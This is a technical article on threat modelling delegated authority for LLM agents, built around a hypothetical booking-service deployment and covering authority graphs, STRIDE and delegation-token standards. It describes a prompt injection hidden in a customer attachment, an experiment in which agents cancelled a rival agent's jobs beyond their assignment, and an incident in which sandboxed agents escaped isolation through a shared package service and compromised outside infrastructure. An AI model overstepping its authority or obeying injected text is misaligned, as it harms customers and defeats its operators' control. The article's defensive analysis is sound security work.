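# Threat modelling for delegated authority in autonomous software agents

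## What delegated authority is and why it needs a threat model

Delegated authority is permission that one party lends another to act on the lender's behalf. A software agent is a program, today usually driven by a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone through tools such as a mail client, a command line or a database connection. An agent does most of its work with borrowed authority. A developer who tells an agent to answer a customer's email has lent it the right to send mail in the developer's name. If the answer depends on the customer's booking, the developer has also lent it access to the database.

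*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models a deployment of this kind. One developer runs a small online booking service for businesses and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a workstation. The developer gives it instructions over the chat app Telegram ("check the latest sign-ups"), and an email plugin lets it read and answer support messages from customers. The agent can run shell commands, and its working folder contains a settings file with the credentials for the production database. That database is the only authoritative record of customers, bookings and invoices, and the web site, the payment process and the reporting dashboard all depend on it. The agent's commands run directly on the workstation because OpenClaw's sandboxing, which would run them inside an isolated container, is off by default. The deployment is hypothetical, but its details come from OpenClaw's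 documented features and default settings.

A customer asks whether a booking can move to Thursday, and the agent that drafts the reply can also read, change or delete every other customer's record. The agent can have this access without anyone having decided that it should, because the database password was stored where the agent could use it.

### What an agent adds to an ordinary program

Programs have worked with delegated authority for decades. A nightly backup job, for example, holds a database password. It runs the same few commands every night, so a reviewer can read them before anyone grants the password. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with the conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance. An agent turns a goal into actions at run time, choosing from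 whatever tools are available, so the person who delegates the authority cannot list beforehand what the agent will do with it.

The text that the model reads also shapes its next action, and in the booking service strangers write much of that text. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the person it works for. A customer of the booking service could attach a file with a line hidden in an HTML comment or in zero-width characters that tells the agent to look up other customers and mail out their records.

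Van hamme and colleagues compare this to code injection, in which the attacker's code runs with all the powers of the program it enters. Existing defences lower the attack's chance of success but do not eliminate it. The developer cannot simply block customers' email, because the agent's job is to read it.

### Who is asking, what they may do, and what stops them

Authentication establishes who is making a request. When the agent connects to the database with the right password, the server authenticates an account. Authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks, for instance whether the account may read the bookings table. Enforcement is allowing or refusing the request when it arrives. If the developer writes "only look up the customer who wrote to you" into the agent's instructions, that sets an authorisation rule but does not enforce it. A database interface that returned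 only that customer's rows would enforce it.

People who build agents often blur this last distinction. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot be an enforcement point (the component that allows or refuses an action), because a model complies only with some probability and leaves no record of a policy decision. They do consider training a useful first filter, since it makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, that an adversary may control everything any agent's model outputs. On either view, the enforcement point has to be outside the model. Bucci, Caballero and Karp state the general point as an axiom in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation: "Authorization without enforcement is advisory."

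A borrower can act under its own name or under someone else's. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another, gives the example of a service A that has to call a backend C for a user B. Under delegation, A presents its own identity together with a note that it is acting for B. Under impersonation, A presents a credential that identifies B, and C cannot tell A from B. The agent in the booking service uses impersonation because it logs in with the product's password. The database log therefore shows the product's account, but not that an agent ran the query or that a customer's email prompted it.

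The scope of a grant is the actions and resources it covers, the conditions that apply, and how long it lasts. In OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one application obtain limited access to an account held with another, a scope is a short label such as `email.send`. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a label does not encode the recipient, the task or the person who asked for it.

Ambient authority is permission that a program uses just by naming a resource. When the agent sends a query that names the bookings table, the server checks which account is connected and runs the query, without the agent specifying which permission it is using. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. For example, a file path is only a name that anyone can type, but the handle an operating system returns when it opens the file is a capability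 for that file and the kind of access granted. An agent that held only a read handle to one customer's booking could not access the rest of the table, even if an email led the model to try.

### Threat modelling from the beginning

Threat modelling is the methodical review of a system's design to find security problems, preferably before anyone has built the thing. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions, which cover:

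1. the system ("What are we working on?")
2. the ways it could fail or come under attack
3. the response, or what the team will "do about it"
4. the quality of the work ("Did we do a good job?")

The questions are simple enough to ask about crossing a busy street, but their wording is deliberate. People often change the opening question to "What are we building?", and Shostack objects that this brings the whole system into the discussion, including finished parts that are hard to change. "Do about it" covers accepting a risk or dropping a feature as well as fixing a flaw. The closing question in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses the phrase "a good enough job", which Shostack finds helpful for beginners but hard to assess over the long run.

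Engineers commonly answer the opening question with a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, Microsoft, 2006) uses circles for processes (running programs), pairs of parallel lines for data stores, arrows for data flows, and rectangles for interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust meet. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a call that crosses this boundary often needs authentication and authorisation, and the data that crosses it may need checking or blocking.

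Hernan and colleagues suggest checking a diagram by making sure that every data store has a reader. For the booking service, this rule of thumb adds the payment process and the dashboard, which a hurried sketch of "the agent and its database" would leave out. They matter because a wrong entry by the agent also affects whatever reads it. The payment process, for example, may act on the entry and send someone a refund.

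STRIDE is a common aid for working out what can go wrong. It lists six kinds of threat, whose initials form its name. Hernan and colleagues pair each kind with the security property it violates.

| Threat | Property at stake | An instance in the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider poses as the developer on Telegram and gives the agent orders |
| Tampering | Integrity | An outsider alters invoices in the database |
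| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer cancels a booking by email and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Customer records reach an outsider |
| Denial of service | Availability | A very expensive query ties up the database and the booking site stops |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer obtains powers that belong to the developer |

The analyst then goes through the diagram element by element. All six threats apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. A bare diagram of the booking service has two interactors (the developer and the customer), one process (the agent), two stores (the database and the working folder) and eight flows, one in each direction between the agent and each of the other four elements. That gives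 4 questions about interactors, 6 about the agent, 6 about stores and 24 about flows, or 40 in all. The work is tedious, but much of its value comes from making the analyst look at places that seemed uninteresting.

### Where delegation strains the method

Every element passes those forty questions when the customer's attachment contains the hidden instruction, yet customer records still leave the company. The customer is real and writes from a real address, so there is no spoofing. Nobody altered the message on its way. The agent is the genuine program with the genuine password, and it is allowed to send email. The database account is allowed to read every row the query covers.

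STRIDE classifies the result as information disclosure. An analyst who considers the customer as well as the agent will also see an elevation of privilege, because someone entitled to ask about one booking has in effect obtained the developer's access to all of them. These categories are of some use here, but they lead the analyst to look for a faulty element, when the fault lies in how sound elements combine. An untrusted message reaches a program that holds a powerful credential, and nothing checks on whose behalf the program uses it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's story about a compiler. Hernan and colleagues conceded the underlying weakness in 2006, when they wrote that they could not show that individually safe components remain safe once joined.

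*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) extends an existing threat category, elevation of privilege, to cover agents that exceed their delegated authority, for example by using a permission that nobody granted or spending past a budget. This works when the limit is written in a form that a machine can check, but it does not help when the developer granted the permission and the agent used it for the wrong purpose. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes this second case, in which the system's permissions formally authorise an action that still violates what the organisation meant its security to achieve.

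Harm doesn't require an attacker either. In another scenario that Van hamme and colleagues modelled, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid". Paid and confirmed bookings disappear too, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment process starts attempting refunds. Microsoft defines tampering as "Unauthorized data modification", but it is hard to call this modification unauthorised when the developer asked for a change to that table through an account with the right to make it. AWS's *SEC01-BP07 Identify threats and prioritize mitigations using a threat model* includes both accidental and intentional events in its definition of threats, and a threat model for an agent needs that wider definition.

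*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines the gap exactly. P is the set of actions that the platform permits, and D is the smaller set that someone has assigned to the agent. A violation is any action that changes something and lies in P but outside D. The problem is familiar from human workplaces, where an engineer with production access who restarts another team's service unasked has caused an incident, even though no control prevented it. When the customer asks to move a booking to Thursday, D is little more than looking up that booking, changing its date and replying, while P is everything that the database account and the shell allow.

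Kanchi also tested whether agents stay inside D when nothing forces them to. In a simulated software-release system, two agents running the same model each prepared a release. Either could cancel the other's jobs, although its written assignment covered only its own. The test involved no injected text or stolen credentials. Kanchi ran each of three models for 52 episodes under each combination of conditions. When the agents' list of actions left out the rival's jobs, no agent interfered with them, though they always had the tool to do so. When the list included those jobs and stated what cancelling them would gain, and the reward depended on beating the rival, agents interfered in 18 episodes with GLM-5, 48 with DeepSeek V3.2 and all 52 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes.

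The set-up is artificial. Kanchi started one agent at a disadvantage and rewarded sabotage, and the developer of a booking service has no reason to do either. The refusals of the newer models also suggest that the high rates will not last. A narrower finding still applies outside the experiment. The permissions stayed the same throughout, yet behaviour went from no interference to constant interference when the reward and the way the system presented the options changed. A reviewer who had studied only the permissions could not have predicted this change.

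A threat model for delegated authority therefore needs some steps that an ordinary data flow diagram and the six categories do not supply. For the booking service, the work runs in this order:

1. Draw who holds authority over the mail and the database, and separately draw whose text can influence the agent.
2. Trace the authority along the chain from the developer to whichever program finally acts, checking at each hop that it has not grown.
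3. Look for confused deputies, the places where a stranger's text can reach a credential that the stranger lacks.
4. Check that a grant still holds at the moment of use, and not merely when the developer made it.
5. Trace each action back to the people and organisations who must answer for it.
6. Choose a catalogue of known threats and write the relevant ones down as statements of a fixed form.
7. Build attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into concrete steps, and score them.
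8. Choose controls and test them against the threats on the list.
9. Judge whether the finished model is good enough to act on.

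## Drawing who holds authority and what can influence the agent

The two drawings, one of authority and one of influence, start from the same inventory of the deployment.

### The booking service in detail

In the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe, OpenClaw's gateway process passes messages between the chat and mail channels, the language model and the tools. The model is Anthropic's Claude, which the agent calls over the network. The tools are a shell, a web browser, file reading and writing, messaging, and a memory that persists between sessions. The agent queries the database by running `psql`, the PostgreSQL command-line client, in the shell. The working folder also holds the product's source code and deployment scripts, and its settings file contains the database password and keys to outside services.

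The analysis lists seven assets: the API credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the agent application, the production database, and the platform's end users. End users count as an asset because the agent can write to them in the developer's name. An attacker who controls the agent could use that trusted channel to ask end users for their passwords.

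In the published case, a single agent both reads the mail and runs the queries. Suppose the developer adds a sub-agent for support email, which is not part of MATRA's example. The sub-agent can read the support inbox and send replies, but it has no shell, browser or database password. To look up or change a booking, it sends a request to the main agent, which runs the query and returns the result. A cautious developer might well choose this design because the program that reads strangers' mail no longer holds the password.

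### Five layers of principals

A principal is any person, organisation or program whose authority or responsibility matters to an action. Surapani and colleagues sort the principals in an agent system into five layers.

| Layer | Role | In the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human user or data subject | Starts or limits the work through a request, data or consent | The developer giving instructions; each customer, for that customer's own data |
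| 1. Operator | Configures the agent, chooses its model and tools, supplies credentials and sets policy | The developer again |
| 2. Orchestrating agent | Interprets the task, picks tools and decides when to act | The main OpenClaw agent |
| 3. Sub-agent | Carries out part of the task | The support sub-agent |
| 4. Tool endpoint | Executes the final operation | The database, the mailbox, the shell, the browser |

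In a company, different people usually fill the top two layers, so a user may ask for something the operator forbids, or the operator may expose a tool that a particular user has no right to use. Here one person fills both, so nobody else reviews what the agent receives. Customers belong in layer 0 because a customer may ask for a change to their own booking, but not to anyone else's. They are easy to leave out because they configure nothing and hold no credentials.

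The layers rank authority, but delegation need not follow a single chain of five. It can branch, merge or run between equals. In the booking service, the main agent starts the sub-agent and then takes requests from it, so delegation also runs back to the main agent.

### One graph for authority, another for influence

Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs because the layers describe authority, and data follows different routes. In a data flow diagram, the arrow from the mailbox to the agent shows that mail arrives, but not whether the agent may act on requests in it.

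The authority graph has an arrow for each grant:

| From | To | What the grant covers | How the borrower holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Main agent | Any command on the workstation | The shell tool, with sandboxing off |
| Developer | Main agent | Everything the product's database account can do | The password in the settings file |
| Developer | Main agent | Messages in the developer's name | The connected messaging accounts |
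| Main agent | Support sub-agent | Reading the support inbox and replying | The email plugin |
| Customer | Developer's business | Handling that customer's own booking | The customer's request, with no credential |

The influence graph (Surapani and colleagues call it the information and provenance graph) has an arrow wherever content can travel:

| Source of text | Who can write it | Which model reads it | Where it can go next |
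|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram messages | The developer, and any outsider who can reach the agent's account | Main agent | Shell, database, outgoing messages |
| Support email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Support sub-agent | Replies to customers, requests to the main agent |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish one | Main agent | Shell, database, outgoing messages |
| Database rows | Customers, through the booking form | Main agent, then the sub-agent | Replies to customers |
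| Workspace files | The developer, and authors of any code or documents copied in | Main agent | Shell, database, outgoing messages |
| Long-term memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | Main agent | Any later session |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever wrote the plugin | Both models | The choice of tool and its arguments |

The mailbox appears in both graphs. In the authority graph it is a resource, and the sub-agent holds a grant to read it and send from it. In the influence graph it is a source of text that strangers write. The grant to read a message does not authorize the sub-agent to follow instructions in it, but a model receives the message in the same stream as its own instructions. The database also belongs in both graphs, which a quick sketch tends to miss. A customer can type an instruction into the notes field of a booking, and it will reach the main agent the next time someone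 looks up that booking.

Nobody can yet reliably draw finer arrows inside the model, with the harmless part of an email leading to the reply and the hostile part leading nowhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, explains the difficulty by supposing that each input carries a label for its source. The only safe assumption is that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. After a few steps everything has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The drawing therefore has to connect every input of a model to all of its outputs. Splitting the work between two models reduces the number of arrows only if something limits what passes between them, and the sub-agent's free-text requests to the main agent impose no such limit.

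### What to record for each tool call

Both graphs apply when an agent calls a tool. The authority graph determines what authority is available for the call, and the influence graph determines whether the content that prompted the call is entitled to use it. Surapani and colleagues list seven items that describe a call, offering the list as a common vocabulary without claiming that it is a formal semantics. The right-hand column gives these items for the customer who wants to move a booking to Thursday.

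| Item | What it records | Moving the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chain | Who passed authority to whom, in order | Developer, main agent, support sub-agent, main agent |
| Operation | What the call does | Update |
| Target | The endpoint or object it acts on | The bookings table in the production database |
| Arguments | The values it supplies | The booking's number and the new date |
| Scope | What the delegated authority covers | The date of a booking that belongs to the sender |
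| Context | The time, and the session or task | The support request that this email opened |
| Provenance | The content that led to the call | The email, its attachment and the sub-agent's request |

PostgreSQL receives the operation, the target, the arguments and the product's login. Any other information has to come from elsewhere, and in the default deployment nobody has written down the scope. The developer gave an instruction such as "handle support", and the main agent's model inferred what that allowed.

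Provenance is useful before the call as well as afterwards. Surapani and colleagues propose labelling every input as a system instruction, a user instruction, a tool response, a retrieved document or a memory entry. The enforcement point would then check whether a source of that kind may cause this action, without having to judge whether the text looks malicious. An attachment requesting a list of all customers would fail that check whether the request was polite or crude.

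### Permission is less than authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority, terms that people often use interchangeably. A permission lets a program act directly on an object. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with. In their example, Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, the Unix file that lists user accounts, and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but still lacks permission, and nobody has broken a rule. His authority depends on both the permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and Alice's behaviour.

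The support sub-agent is in Bob's position. It has no permission on the database, so a diagram of permissions correctly shows no line between them. But if the main agent answers every request from the sub-agent, the sub-agent has authority to read every customer's record, and the diagram understates what it can cause.

Miller and Shapiro describe how this goes wrong in an investigation. Karger and Herbert had proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. The list contains only permissions, so if Alice followed good practice and gave Bob limited access through an intermediary program, Bob is missing from it. The developer also followed good practice by withholding the password from the sub-agent that reads hostile mail, and a list of programs that hold the password now omits that sub-agent.

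*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern among present-day agents. An agent that lacks a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the receiving agent treats the request as authorized. In a variant, the first agent configures and launches a new agent to take the forbidden action.

The intermediary can be a shared service rather than an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service that supplied software packages. A permission diagram would show that they could fetch packages, but the service could also make outbound requests for them, and they could write to it, which let them communicate across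 runs that were supposed to be isolated. They went on to compromise infrastructure at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without an outside attacker directing them.

The refunds that follow a mistaken cancellation in the booking service are a less obvious example, because the main agent causes them without using any payment tool.

Nobody can predict in general what Alice will do with the file. But Miller and Shapiro show that the arrangement of permissions alone gives a safe upper limit on authority, provided the analyst assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. Whether a program can reach a given resource then has one of two answers, a reliable "no" or a "maybe". For the sub-agent, the answer is "maybe" for every row in the database, because a permitted path runs through the main agent.

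An analyst who knows how a program behaves can set a tighter limit. Suppose the developer replaces the main agent on that path with a short lookup program that accepts the sender's verified address and returns only that sender's bookings. After reading the code, the analyst can change "maybe every row" to "no rows except the sender's". Miller and Shapiro advise using the looser limit for potential adversaries and the tighter one only for components whose behaviour there is reason to trust. The analyst therefore has to decide which group each program belongs in.

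### Assumptions to write down about the adversary

The first thing to write down is who can put text before the agent. Van hamme and colleagues select four threat sources for the booking service:

- a malicious customer, with little technical skill but a legitimate way in through support email
- a competitor, with moderate skill, who uses email or poisoned web pages
- an opportunistic outsider, who plants instructions on pages that the agent may browse
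- accident, since the agent acts without asking for confirmation

The review by Surapani and colleagues adds positions that a solo developer could overlook, such as a tool provider who writes a misleading description or an insider who grants too much. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor outside the agent's reach, more broadly assumes an attacker who knows the system's design and policy and may control every input that the operator has not declared trusted. Distrusting inputs by default is easier to maintain than a list of possible attackers, since a newly added plugin is treated as hostile until someone decides otherwise.

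The next entry is the trusted computing base, the parts whose failure would void every guarantee. *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts the identity provider, the components that decide and enforce policy, the signed policy, the approval service and the audit store as trusted. It treats model outputs, retrieved content, tool outputs, messages from sub-agents and natural-language instructions from any source, including the user, as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also requires trust in the host operating system and the mechanism that isolates the agent.

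This entry is hard to fill in for the default booking service. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers no guarantees for policies that permit actions that could compromise the trusted parts, such as changing the policy. The main agent has an unrestricted shell on the workstation that stores OpenClaw's configuration, and Van hamme and colleagues list weakened security controls as a possible impact of a configuration change. A control on that workstation cannot be trusted while the agent could rewrite it. The database server can go on the list if the agent cannot log in to the server's own machine and the product's account cannot change its own permissions.

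The remaining entry states how much of the model the attacker controls, and the sources differ on this. Surapani and colleagues regard models as unreliable judges of authorisation but do not assume they are malicious. In *Kairos*, the attacker controls untrusted inputs but not the model directly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) treats control of the model as a separate part of the threat model. It assumes that the model may obey any content it has read and, in doing so, may use anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. *Delegation Without Trust* makes the strongest assumption, that the attacker chooses the model's entire output.

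The choice changes the analysis of the booking service. If only text the model has read can influence its output, a session in which the main agent has read only the developer's Telegram message is safe from customers, and keeping their text away from the main agent is worth some effort. If the attacker can choose the output regardless of what the model has read, that session is as dangerous as any other, and only the agent's credentials and connections limit what the attacker can do.

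### The case for assuming full control

*Delegation Without Trust*, whose authors work for a company that sells such controls, states the principle: "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that attackers repeatedly broke model-based defences in computer vision, and that persistent attackers have since done the same with language models. The paper makes no assumption about how models behave, hostile or otherwise, so a conclusion about the system still holds when the developer switches to another model. The same analysis covers mistakes. A database role that cannot cancel paid bookings blocks the cancellation whether a customer planted the instruction or the model left out a condition.

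The best evidence on the other side is that models have become much harder to hijack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in material the agent reads for its work. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. They succeeded against GPT 5.6 Luna, the worst of the other models listed, in 43.9% of cases within 15 attempts. In September 2026 Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external benchmark of this kind.

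Those are large improvements, and a developer choosing a model should care about them. But the assumption of full control is still needed, because an open inbox lets attackers keep trying with little effort. If 50 attackers each made 15 attempts against a model with the 2.0% rate, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Benchmark rates may not carry over to a small booking service, where attackers may be fewer and less skilled, but a single success could expose every customer's record. An analyst can use the measured rate to judge how often an attack will get through, and the assumption of full control to work out how much damage would follow.

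### What the assumption costs

Some ways of enforcing limits outside the model take a lot of work. The best-known example is CaMeL, a defence in which a planning model writes a program from the user's trusted request and an interpreter runs it under a fixed policy. The planner must finish the program before it sees any tool output, so that hostile text cannot alter the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planner must therefore know the structure of each tool's output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can work it out from the output itself. Someone has to document what every tool returns, which the paper considers a modest, one-time job.

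The running costs can be larger. *CapLite* (2026) reports tests in which CaMeL used 93,700 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) per episode, against 28,000 for an undefended agent. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. The worst result for usefulness comes from *ActGuard* (2026), where CaMeL stopped every attack on the AgentDyn benchmark but completed none of the legitimate tasks while under attack.

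These overheads come from one design, however. The defence that *CapLite* proposes let no attack through and used 17,100 tokens per episode, fewer than the agent with no defence. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested enforcement at the operating-system level. This enforcement usually blocks only the offending subprocess or network connection, so the agent sees the failure and can try another way. Task completion fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models. Both low figures come from the defences' own designers.

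Adding these controls does not guarantee any protection. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two of them to agents that work through a shell. One was in the style of CaMeL, and the other was Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the undefended agent. Progent also cut task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The researchers limit the finding to their own adaptations, but it is still relevant to the booking service, where the main agent works mostly through a shell and a single permitted command can do almost anything.

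Some controls use no extra tokens but remove a feature. If the developer makes the agent's database account read-only, no email can lead the agent to change a booking through that account, but the agent also cannot move the customer's appointment to Thursday. To restore that task, the developer would have to write and maintain a separate function that checks who asked and then changes the date of a single booking.

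## Tracing authority along a delegation chain

Suppose the developer writes that function and puts it behind a small bookings service, so that no agent logs in to the database with the product's password. Each call to the service must then carry evidence of what the caller is allowed to do. That evidence must stay accurate as authority passes from the developer to the main agent and then to the support sub-agent, so the analyst checks it one hop at a time.

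### The forms a grant can take

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six forms of delegation. Several of them can apply to the same grant.

| Form | What the borrower may do | In the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the lender may do | The main agent holds the database password |
| Scoped | A subset of the lender's actions or resources | The sub-agent may read and move bookings but not cancel them |
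| Conditional | Act while a stated condition holds | The sub-agent may act only on an open support request |
| Depth-bounded | Pass the authority on at most K times | With K = 1, the main agent may start the sub-agent, which may start nothing |
| Temporal | Act between stated times | The grant ends with the working day |
| Group | Act once several principals approve | Deleting a customer needs the developer and the accountant |

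Setting K to 0, which bans an agent from passing on its authority, can backfire even though it looks cautious. Bucci and colleagues count such a ban as a failure in its own right, because people who cannot share part of their access share all of it. A developer who wanted a support sub-agent under the ban would probably copy the main agent's credential into it.

Ibrahim and Li equate full delegation with impersonation. It is safer to keep the two apart, because full delegation concerns how much authority the borrower gets, while impersonation concerns whose name it acts under. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) allows for impersonation that is limited in scope, limited in duration or restricted to a single use.

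### A chain in formal terms

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, defines delegation precisely enough for a program to check it. A delegation token is a record with nine fields:

τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h, t, sig)

The field src is the lender and dst is the borrower. The scope σ is the set of permitted actions, ι is the purpose of the task, and π lists the policies that apply. The field h is a hash of the previous token, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that token. The last two fields are the expiry time and a signature.

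A sequence of tokens τ₀, τ₁, …, τₙ is a valid chain if it meets three conditions:

- **Human root:** the lender in τ₀ is a human user.
- **Continuity:** the borrower in each token is the lender in the next, so τᵢ.dst = τᵢ₊₁.src.
- **Hash link:** each token after the first contains the hash of the one before it, so τᵢ.h = H(τᵢ₋₁).

None of these conditions limits what the tokens permit. Attenuation is a separate requirement that each token permit only what the previous one does (σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ). Because inclusion is transitive, σₙ ⊆ σ₀, so the last borrower can hold only permissions that the developer lent at the start.

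In the design where the sub-agent sends its requests back to the main agent, the chain has three tokens:

| Token | From | To | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ₀ | Developer | Main agent | Read, move and cancel bookings; read invoices; send mail |
| τ₁ | Main agent | Support sub-agent | Read and move bookings; send mail |
| τ₂ | Support sub-agent | Main agent | Read and move bookings |

The main agent receives authority twice, with different scopes. When it runs a query for the sub-agent, it should use only the scope in τ₂, although it still holds τ₀. If it uses τ₀ instead, a customer's email can lead to access to the invoices, even though every token is valid and each hop has a narrower scope than the last.

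Using the symbol ⊆ also assumes that a program can compare two scopes. Ibrahim and Li point out that this ordering differs between domains. Someone has to decide whether `booking:move` falls inside `booking:write`, since a program that compares the labels as text will treat it as outside. Patil addresses this with a manifest that maps each scope label to exact API calls. A sub-agent's manifest is its parent's, restricted to the sub-agent's own scope. In Patil's example, an agent with the scope `read_records` can query the records, but a proxy blocks it from sending data to an outside address.

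In *SentinelAgent*, one central service checks the inclusion and is the only one that can sign tokens. Patil tested the design with a model checker, which explored 2.7 million states and found no violation. Patil acknowledges that this result does not cover the service's code, on which a running system also depends. The purpose check is far weaker because it relies on a small language model to judge whether a subtask contradicts the original goal. In a stress test, 20 of 23 carefully reworded malicious subtasks got past it.

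A strict chain also leaves out a legitimate case that Bucci and colleagues allow, in which a borrower adds permissions that it holds independently. For example, Alice can lend Bob one permission, and Bob can ask Carol to act with both that permission and one of his own. Bob's request seems to widen the authority he was given if an analyst compares it only with Alice's grant. The analyst should draw two chains that join at Carol and check each against its own root.

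### The booking chain in OAuth Token Exchange

If the sub-agent calls the bookings service directly, it and the main agent obtain their tokens from an authorization server like this:

1. The developer signs in, and the server issues a token whose subject is the developer.
2. The main agent sends the server that token as the `subject_token` and its own credential as the `actor_token`. The new token still has the developer as its subject and adds the main agent as the actor.
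3. The main agent passes the new token to the sub-agent along with the task. The sub-agent exchanges it in the same way, using its own credential, naming the bookings service as the audience and asking for a narrower scope.

The final token contains these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "booking-auth-server",
  "aud": "bookings-service",
  "exp": 1796490000,
  "sub": "developer",
  "scope": "booking:read booking:move",
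  "act": {
    "sub": "support-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "main-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the principal whose authority the token conveys. The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each `act` nested within another identifies the previous actor.

Under the standard, the bookings service must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, here the support sub-agent, when deciding whether to allow a call. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only", so the service may record that the main agent took part but may not base its decision on that.

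If the sub-agent goes back through the main agent, the main agent becomes the current actor and the sub-agent moves one level in. Under this rule, a service that follows the standard cannot then refuse the call on the ground that a program that reads strangers' mail is in the chain. Any limit the developer wants on such calls has to be in a top-level claim such as `scope`.

The standard does not require attenuation either. A request may omit `scope`, and the server's policy determines how broad the new token is. The `actor_token` is also optional, and if the sub-agent omits it, the result is impersonation. The optional `may_act` claim identifies a party that may become the actor for a given subject, and the server can use it to reject anyone else.

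A token request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service, so a sub-agent that needs to read bookings and send mail should request two tokens. Exchanging a token does not cancel the old one, so the sub-agent still has the token from step 2. That token should name the sub-agent as its audience, so that the bookings service rejects it if the sub-agent presents it there.

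### Tokens that a holder can narrow

The simplest alternative is for the main agent to give the sub-agent its own token. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it without further proof. The service then cannot tell the two agents apart, the sub-agent has the main agent's full scope, and nothing records the delegation.

Other formats let a holder narrow a token without asking a server. A Macaroon does this with a chain of keyed hashes. The issuing service has a secret key K and computes the first hash from the token's identifier. Whoever adds a restriction uses the current hash as the key for the next one:

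- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only booking 4417")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "no cancellations")

The main agent sends the sub-agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. The sub-agent can add a third restriction, but it would need s₁ to remove the second, and it cannot compute s₁ from s₂. The service has K, so it can repeat the calculation and then apply every restriction.

Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so any service that has the issuer's public key can check a token. In UCAN and ZCAP, each delegator signs a delegation that names the recipient's public key, and the recipient signs its requests with the matching private key.

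| Method | Who can narrow the scope | What the bookings service can check | Does a copied token work for a thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a bearer token | Nobody along the chain | That the token is genuine | Yes |
| Token Exchange | The authorization server, if its policy requires it | The server's signature, the subject and the current actor | Yes, if it is a bearer token |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | Any holder | That nobody has removed a restriction | Usually, within the restrictions |
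| UCAN or ZCAP | Each lender | Each lender's signature and the borrower's signature on the request | No, without the private key |

### Do signed hops protect the chain better?

Bucci and colleagues argue that ZCAP and UCAN have a structural advantage over Token Exchange because signatures protect the record of the delegation chain. In Token Exchange, they say, only the authorization server can read that record, and nothing prevents tampering. Their organisation, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, backs ZCAP and UCAN as leading candidates for delegated authority.

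The claim about Token Exchange is too strong as worded. The server is not the only party with access, because the bookings service has to read the current actor to apply the standard's own rule. If the service cannot read the token itself, it can query the server, and the standard lets the server return the `act` claim in its response. Issuers also typically sign such tokens, and a signature over the whole token covers the nested actors. If the sub-agent tampered with the token in the example above by deleting `main-agent`, the signature would no longer match. The criticism does apply to deployments that leave their tokens unsigned, which RFC 8693 permits.

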